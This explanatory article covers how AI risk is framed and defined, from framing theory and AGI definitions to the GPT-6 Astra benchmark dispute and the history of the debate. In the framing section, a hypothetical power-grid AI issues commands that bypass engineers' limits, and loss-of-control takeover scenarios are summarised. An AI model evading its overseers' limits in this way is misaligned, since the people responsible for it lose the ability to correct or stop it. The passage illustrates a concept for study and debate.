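# The public vocabulary of advanced AI risk: terms, framing and democratic debate

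## What are people arguing about, and what is a frame?

The public vocabulary of advanced AI risk consists of the words that citizens, journalists and legislators use to discuss what powerful artificial intelligence (AI) might do to society. Some, such as "AGI" and "superintelligence", name kinds of AI, while others, such as "existential risk" and "loss of control", name things that could go wrong. People who have never read a technical paper now see these words in news reports, opinion polls and draft laws, and the choice of word can affect what they think the problem is.

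People in the debate worry about two kinds of harm. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, lost jobs and harm to children. Loss of control, human extinction and similar outcomes are usually called "long-term risks", although some of the people who warn of them expect them within a few years.

### Five basic terms

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes only consequences, so a system could qualify without thinking at all like a human.

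Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It has no agreed test, so informed people can disagree about whether a particular system is AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. An AGI would do the intellectual work of a chemist or a lawyer about as well as a person does, while a superintelligence would do it far better than the best chemists and lawyers.

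An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they lost.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes very similar wording from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, about humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

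These are working definitions. Specialists define AGI and superintelligence in competing ways, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that definitions of loss of control vary too much to be combined into a common one. The five terms also refer to different things. People could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence, and a transformative technology might not threaten anyone's survival.

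### What a frame does

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects of it and so suggests a cause, a judgement or a remedy. Scholars of social movements, juries, foreign policy and the media all use the word, but Druckman (2001) remarked that "frame" and "framing" typically lack a consistent definition. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whom Druckman quotes, saw frames as basic elements in how people organise their understanding of a situation. Scholars of political news usually mean a feature of messages, and they often start from the account in *Framing*, by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993).

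Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not perform all four of these functions. A single sentence may perform several, and many sentences perform none. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters using this frame picked out certain events abroad, such as civil wars, as problems. They identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels' actions as atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

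What a writer leaves out can matter as much as what they include. Entman observes that before the first war between the United States and Iraq, American elites argued about whether to fight at once or to impose sanctions first and probably fight later. Journalists covered this disagreement at length, but both positions fell within one frame, which left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Hardly anyone in authority argued for negotiation, so reporters did not treat it as news, few members of the public took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

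Entman places frames in four locations: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. In his account, a reader's existing ideas may make a passing remark memorable or cause the reader to overlook a heavily repeated theme. Researchers who count frames in newspaper coverage therefore still have to find out how readers interpreted it.

### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

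Political scientists, including Dennis Chong and James Druckman in a 2007 review of framing theory, distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalence frames present the same facts in different words, while emphasis frames stress different aspects of an issue.

The classic equivalence experiment is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that "200 people will be saved" under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that "400 people will die" under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that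 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

| What would happen | Wording in lives saved (152 respondents) | Wording in deaths (155 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| For certain, 200 live and 400 die | 72% chose it | 22% chose it |
| One-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 28% chose it | 78% chose it |

Both columns describe the same two outcomes. The expected number of survivors is also the same in every cell, because a third of 600 is 200. Yet most of the first group took the certain outcome and most of the second group took the gamble.

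Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so most people choose the sure programme. But 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so most people choose the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths. The respondents were students answering short classroom questionnaires about an imaginary epidemic, which is quite different from making a real public decision, though Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

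Entman uses this experiment to illustrate the power of framing, but it differs from his cold war case. Neither version of the disease problem assigns blame or explains where the disease came from. And a person who chooses the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other is being inconsistent, since only the wording has changed.

Emphasis frames need not involve any such mistake. Entman cites a finding by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock that a majority of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Both considerations are real, and respondents gave weight to the one the question stressed. Entman adds that someone with strong convictions about civil liberties might reject mandatory testing under either wording.

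Most framing of AI is of this second kind. For example, a power company might let an AI system run its grid. To keep up with competitors, managers gradually stop checking the system's decisions. When engineers later try to limit what it can do, the system issues commands that bypass the limit. One reporter leads with the managers, and presents the problem as people handing over decisions because of commercial pressure. The blame then falls on the company, and the obvious remedy is a rule about which decisions a human must make. A second reporter leads with the commands, and presents the problem as a machine escaping oversight because of how engineers built or trained it. The remedy is then better testing and a reliable way to switch the system off. Both reports are accurate, and they correspond to what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*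 (2026), following an earlier international report, calls passive and active loss of control.

Public and scholarly discussion tends to focus on the second story. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), writers on the subject typically imagine a takeover by a capable AI system whose aims conflict with human ones. The paper argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. A reader who knows only the takeover version may see nothing wrong at the power company until the engineers intervene.

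### Salience and agenda-setting

Salience is how important people rank an issue against others, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter may believe that superintelligence would be very dangerous and still put it well below hospital waiting times when choosing a candidate. (Entman uses the same word for something else, namely how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience.)

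Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think, but is remarkably successful at telling them what to think about. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked each to name the main issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they classified the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied most of the town's political news.

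The two lists matched almost exactly. The correlation between the weight of major news items on the main issues and the voters' own judgements was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match. The judgements of voters who leaned towards one candidate usually matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about that candidate's party, which is evidence against the idea that people simply attend to their own side.

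McCombs and Shaw say that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis. They compared voters as a group with the media as a group, and did not track what any individual read and thought. They can answer the suggestion that editors were following the voters, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill. It is harder to rule out that events such as the Vietnam War could have influenced both what the media covered and what voters thought was important.

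Agenda-setting and framing have since drawn closer together. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how researchers who first asked which issues the news made prominent went on to ask which attributes of an issue it stressed. For AI, the two effects can still occur separately. A month of headlines about chatbots could lead people to rank AI as a more important issue without changing anyone's view of what should be done about it.

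### Persuasion and deliberation

In *Reframing "Framing"*, Will Friedman distinguishes framing to persuade from framing for deliberation, in which people weigh reasons together before settling on a view. He wrote for Public Agenda, a nonpartisan American organisation that studies public opinion and runs civic discussions. An advocate who frames to persuade defines an issue in a way that favours their side, hoping the audience will do what the advocate wants. Someone who frames for deliberation sets out the range of positions so that citizens can better decide what they themselves want.

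Friedman's example of the latter is a discussion guide on abortion that presents three perspectives. The first would prohibit or sharply restrict abortion, because the unborn child has a right to life. The second would leave the decision to the pregnant woman. The third would permit abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it afterwards, out of respect for differing convictions. Each perspective has its own diagnosis and prescription, so each is a full frame in Entman's terms. The guide invites people to mix the perspectives or add their own.

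Campaigners and moderators judge a framing by different standards. A campaigner for or against a treaty on superintelligence wants a framing that leads more people to agree and to act by signing a petition, donating or writing to a legislator. The moderator of a citizens' discussion wants one that helps people understand the issue better, give rival views a fair hearing, and reach a considered judgement, meaning one they still hold after weighing its costs and the objections to it. An advertisement may win more agreement precisely because it omits the best counterargument, and a discussion guide may succeed even if opinion remains as divided as before. Even a large rise in agreement therefore cannot show by itself that a framing helped anyone to think.

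Friedman thinks deliberation needs advocates, because without them there would be nothing to deliberate about. He also thinks that without some help sorting the advocates' claims, many citizens screen out everything except what they already believe, or give up on public issues. He distinguishes honest advocacy, in which speakers mean what they say, from manipulative advocacy, but concedes that the line is often hard to draw. He argues that too much of the framing aimed at citizens is dishonest, and that money and position allow some frames to crowd out others. He gives examples of the influence of money and position, but his claim about dishonesty rests on a general impression, without a count.

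### Why share terms at all?

Citizens can disagree productively only if they are disagreeing about the same thing. Suppose a parliament debates a ban on superintelligence, and half the members take the word to mean any advanced chatbot while the other half take it to mean a system that outperforms all of humanity. Whatever the result of the vote, nobody will be able to say what the majority decided, and voters won't be able to check whether their representatives kept a promise about superintelligence.

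Entman raises a related difficulty about public opinion. Suppose three ways of framing a proposal win 40, 50 and 60 per cent approval. Adopting the version with 60 per cent is not automatically the most democratic choice. To identify the public's "real" opinion, people would first have to agree which frame was the most accurate and fair. Shared terms do not remove that difficulty, but they at least let people see that the three polls were about one proposal.

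Sharing terms also carries a risk, because a term can have a frame built into it. Entman gives the example of "affirmative action", which he takes from the sociologist William Gamson. Once such a term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one may lose credibility or not be understood. Some AI terms may also carry frames. "Long-term risks" hints that the danger is far off. "Loss of control" implies that people have control now, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* criticizes existing work for often failing to explain what being in control would consist of.

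A definition prejudges the argument least when it specifies what would count as an instance and leaves open how likely that is, when it might happen, who would be to blame and what anyone should do. The definition of existential risk above meets that standard. An engineer who thinks AI may well end humanity can accept it, and so can a civil rights lawyer who thinks the scenario is a fantasy that distracts from biased decisions. They would still disagree about the evidence and how to spend public money, but each would know what the other was claiming.

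## Do AGI, superintelligence and related terms have agreed meanings?

AGI, superintelligence and related terms do not have agreed meanings. Each has at least one well-known definition, but people coined the terms for different purposes. Some definitions concern what a system can do, others what it does to society, and others how much harm it could cause.

### Where the terms came from

"Superintelligence" has the steadiest meaning of these terms. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made "superintelligence" the usual word, mainly through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future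 Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the book's tentative definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is based on ability and leaves open whether the intellect is dangerous, or even whether it is a machine.

The details still shift. Müller and Bostrom's paper reports a survey of AI experts, and its question on the subject was about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. "Most professions" is an easier standard than virtually all domains, while "every human" is a harder one than humans in general. (The US executive branch's "Super Intelligence", a name for all artificial intelligence, is a separate usage.)

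The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in a paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. He used it for systems that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. Few people noticed the phrase until the early 2000s, when the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised it to distinguish their aim from the specialised programs that most of the field was writing. Only a minority of researchers used the term when Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They left it out of the questionnaire because it would have associated the survey with one group, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

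OpenAI's 2018 Charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, breadth and autonomy. Economic value only determines which tasks count, so a system locked in a laboratory could meet the definition without replacing a single worker, even though people often call it an economic definition. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed on a definition based on money itself, treating AGI as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits.

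In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such phrases with a test. They define an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a standard theory from human intelligence testing that divides cognition into broad abilities. They use ten of these, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. Each counts for 10 per cent of the score, and 100 per cent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. They exclude physical skills and warn that the score does not directly predict automation.

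Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of human extinction, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about current AI. People who expect very different things from the technology can evidently agree on a way to measure it. But the equal weights are a choice, and someone who thought reasoning mattered more than speed would get a different total from the same results.

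Readers can disagree about how even a careful definition of AGI applies to current systems. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems by the depth and breadth of their performance. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that this scheme places leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that it classes them as "Competent" narrow AI, outside every level of AGI. Aguilera Briones is correct, since the original paper lists ChatGPT as an example of Emerging AGI.

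ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI systems, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system that knew a great deal but learned less efficiently than a human would not count as AGI.

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced "transformative AI" in a 2016 post on its website because he wanted a term that did not depend on how humanlike a system is. The term defines AI by its consequences, so nobody can confirm that a system is transformative until society has begun to change. This makes it more useful for planning than for deciding when a law should apply.

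The term "frontier AI" spread in 2023. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues used it in *Frontier AI Regulation* for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The British government, which hosted a summit on AI safety in November, used it for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, without requiring a potential for serious harm.

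| Term | Definition | What it requires | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains | Ability |
| AGI | OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Works autonomously and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Ability, at tasks chosen by economic value |
| AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in ten cognitive abilities | Ability |
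| AGI | ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Ability to learn |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky (2016) | Brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Effect on the economy and society |
| Frontier AI | Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Is highly capable and could pose severe risks to public safety | Ability and danger |

### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

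OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly described AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials.

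Much of the argument that followed was about ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into simple turn-based games it has not seen before, with no instructions. The system has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and reach it. Humans can solve all the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember from one step to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with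 reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had argued for the more generous set-up since July, when it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument has some merit, since a person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody regards that as outside help. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

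The two scores do not conflict, because one measures the model alone and the other measures the model together with its maker's software. News reports mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own coverage had set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8, still an enormous improvement. TNW also reports that a harness built by the chip company Nvidia took a competing model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its 99.9 per cent score would therefore need a reason not to call Opus 5 one too.

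ARC Prize would not call Astra an AGI based on either score. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect result would not prove AGI, because the games' fixed rules and closed goals do not represent the complexity of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found the result impressive but made the same point, and added that the test's name should not mislead anyone.

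How does Astra do against three of the definitions in the table?

Under ARC Prize's definition, the evidence is strong but narrow. When run through the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, so in these games it learned at least as efficiently as people. But the definition covers any skill a human can acquire, and a set of puzzle games cannot show that Astra learns every such skill as efficiently.

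OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the definition in its own Charter, which depends on outperforming people at work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. Without scores for human workers on the same tasks, these figures cannot show that Astra outperforms people. GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, would be a more relevant test, but EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement gave no GDPval score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on a related test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis.

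Hendrycks and colleagues published before Astra existed, so someone would have to run their tests on it. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics on those tests, so Astra's reported 98 per cent on research-level mathematics problems would not raise the score further. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A system that still scored zero there could reach at most 90 per cent overall, even with full marks in everything else.

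Current systems clearly count as AGI under a looser standard based on task performance. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human intelligence tests, learning efficiency or graded levels. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and calls for independent checks. Still, if the systems of 2025 were AGI by the performance standard, Astra certainly is too, and the threshold had already been crossed when it arrived in September 2026.

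Some people have judged whether AGI has arrived without defining it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived". Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. He proposed a ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

### How definitions move the dates

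Forecasts of AGI vary for the same reason. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, runs separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system", each with detailed criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding definition in April and May 2026 and published the answers in June.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date | Conditions |
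|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026: "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, a reading puzzle test and a school maths exam, and masters a hard video game | August 2028 | Someone must publicly announce the system |
| Metaculus, July 2026: "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, answers exam questions in many subjects, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 | Someone must publicly announce the system |
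| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026: AGI | AI does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance |

A newspaper could accurately report that forecasters expect "general AI" in 2028, 2032 or 2050, depending on the definition. The definitions also cannot be neatly ranked by difficulty. The 2032 question includes a robotics task that the 2050 definition leaves out, but does not require a system to beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer.

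Different people answered the questions, so the definitions may not explain the whole 22-year gap. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, about the same demanding definition. They gave 2047, close to the experts' 2050, so the choice between those two groups made little difference. Similar numbers of people answered the two Metaculus questions, and the resulting dates are only four years apart. None of the forecasters had seen Astra.

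The condition on the 2050 figure matters as much as the definition. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but it means the experts think AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2040, also came with conditions. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they left answers of "never" out of the averages.

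In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported on a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers differ by 69 years. Part of the difference seems to come from the wording alone, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Legislators who want to know how long they have should ask what the forecasters had in mind, and whether a milestone that some of them expect in 2028 belongs under "long-term risks".

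### Objections to the terms

Some critics think particular words do harm. In *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Gina Helfrich argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". A frontier suggests empty land awaiting settlers, but historical frontiers were other people's homes. In her view, the word presents the companies as pioneers and their advance as inevitable progress. This argument is about connotation and does not show that the term changes how readers think. Another objection is practical. The frontier moves, so a model can drop out of the category when a rival releases a better one, even though the older model's dangers have not changed.

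In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a poor aim for science, whatever it is called. In their view, it creates an illusion of consensus, since researchers who seem to share the goal may want quite different things. It also makes weak science easier, because nobody can say what would count as failure, and it hides value judgements about which abilities matter and who should benefit. They recommend a larger number of more specific goals. A defender could answer that broad ambitions have often organised productive research and that generality distinguishes the newer systems from earlier software, but neither point gives researchers a way to test whether they have succeeded.

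Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, sees the vagueness as useful to the companies. A promise set in an indefinite future is almost impossible to check now, so it can hold investors' attention for years. Disappointment is much harder to recover from when the technology is narrowly defined, as insulin is. He argues that such promises sideline democratic oversight and make private firms look like the natural stewards of the future. His evidence is statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, which can show how they talk but not how much investment depends on the vagueness. Siegler makes a similar point more bluntly, calling AGI a marketing term.

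The most basic objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. A column in the technology publication ITWeb argues that "superintelligence" treats distinct capacities, such as recall, reasoning and sound judgement, as a single property that engineers can simply increase. Müller and Bostrom conceded that it was unclear whether intelligence could be measured along one dimension.

A single measure of intelligence has some basis in humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that the AI debate has made little reference to this research. But a pattern found in people need not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would suggest a brain injury in a person.

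This objection applies more strongly to "AGI" than to "superintelligence". If a system is far above people in some abilities and far below them in others, whether it "matches" a human depends on how one weights the abilities. A system that greatly exceeded humans in virtually every domain would come out ahead on almost any weighting, so Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale.

### Can people agree on action without agreeing on words?

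The usual reply to complaints that these terms are vague is that people manage with vague words in other areas. The ITWeb column is sceptical of superintelligence, but concludes that citizens need not settle whether machines will become superintelligent before demanding independent testing, incident reporting and consequences for preventable failures. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years and someone who thinks the idea is nonsense could both vote for those measures.

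Confusion over words does not seem to be the main obstacle to agreement about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running science and technology interview series. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and sorted the points where the arguments diverged into five types. On average, 40.1 per cent were about causes, 25.7 per cent about forecasts, 19.0 per cent about present facts, 11.1 per cent about values and the remaining 4 per cent or so about definitions.

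Their example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what the technology can do today. Shared definitions would not settle their disagreement, which is over whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

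The finding supports the reply, with some reservations. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Guests on a long technical podcast also have time to explain their terms, but a voter reading a headline gets no such explanation. Definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where people disagree about what a real relationship is, although that sample was too small to be sure.

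Vague terms are a much bigger problem when a specific action depends on whether they apply. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Without a test for AGI, it is hard to tell when OpenAI would have to keep that promise.

A large amount of money once depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, it would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. Willison's (2026) history of the clause records that the companies still described the contractual definition as unchanged in February 2026. In April they amended the deal so that the payments run through 2030, replacing a milestone that people could dispute with a fixed date. OpenAI (2026) said the new agreement was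 meant to provide simplicity and predictability, and did not say that the definition had failed.

Narrower terms have worked better as triggers for action. The week Brockman left the AGI question to users, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried explains that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore restricted the most powerful of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, without having to decide whether Astra was generally intelligent. But the company wrote the threshold, applied it to its own product and chose the response. Aguilera Briones argues that any definition with public consequences needs an audit of who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies the result and who may change the standard.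 By those criteria, a precise threshold controlled by one company is still a weak basis for public rules.

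## How did debate move from bias and jobs to loss of control and extinction?

In the 2010s, public debate about AI mostly concerned systems that companies and governments were already using. Loss of control and extinction were minority topics until 2023, when some of the people building AI began to warn about them in public. By late 2026, legislators were arguing about whether to ban superintelligence. Bias, job losses and other present harms remained part of the debate throughout.

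### Bias, privacy and jobs in the 2010s

Journalists uncovered several of the cases that made algorithmic bias a public issue. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, software American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. The software's maker disputed the analysis. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose both cases.

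Privacy became a political issue in much the same way. In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and Congress summoned Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Prospect (2026) reports that a senator asked him whether emails sent within WhatsApp informed advertisers, although WhatsApp is not an email service.

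Worries about jobs rested more on forecasts. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk from computerisation. The estimate concerned possible future losses, so reporters could not yet interview the affected workers as they could a parent whom an algorithm had wronged. In this respect the automation debate resembled the debate about superintelligence, which Bostrom's book brought to a wider audience in 2014.

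People were already discussing loss of control in those years. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in the most recent years as in the 1980s. Worry about AI's effect on work also rose sharply, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period.

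The finding about loss of control is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They also included film plots in their definition of loss of control, giving the example of Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Some of the increase may therefore reflect interest in science fiction.

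Fast and Horvitz cite a front-page *New York Times* story from 2009 about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting. Articles about AI became much more frequent from late that year. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, and they also point to progress in neural networks at the time.

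By 2018, four years before ChatGPT, at least one researcher already thought that the British press favoured sensational existential threats over more urgent and realistic dangers. J. Scott Brennen argued this in a study of 760 British articles about AI, which Roe and Perkins (2023) summarise in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*. He also found that right-leaning outlets concentrated on economics and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination, ethics and privacy.

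### From a pause letter to a summit in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could use it to write essays, jokes and computer code. Earlier controversies had each involved a system built for one task, such as scoring defendants. A general-purpose chatbot raised questions about schools, offices, elections and the future of AI at once, which gave people who had long worried about more powerful systems a much larger audience.

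On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. AI researchers and technology executives signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The letter covered both familiar harms and long-term risks, but the long-term risks got most of the attention. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

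Some researchers thought the letter directed attention to the wrong dangers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a reply from the DAIR Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias. She and her co-authors called for a focus on concrete harms from existing systems.

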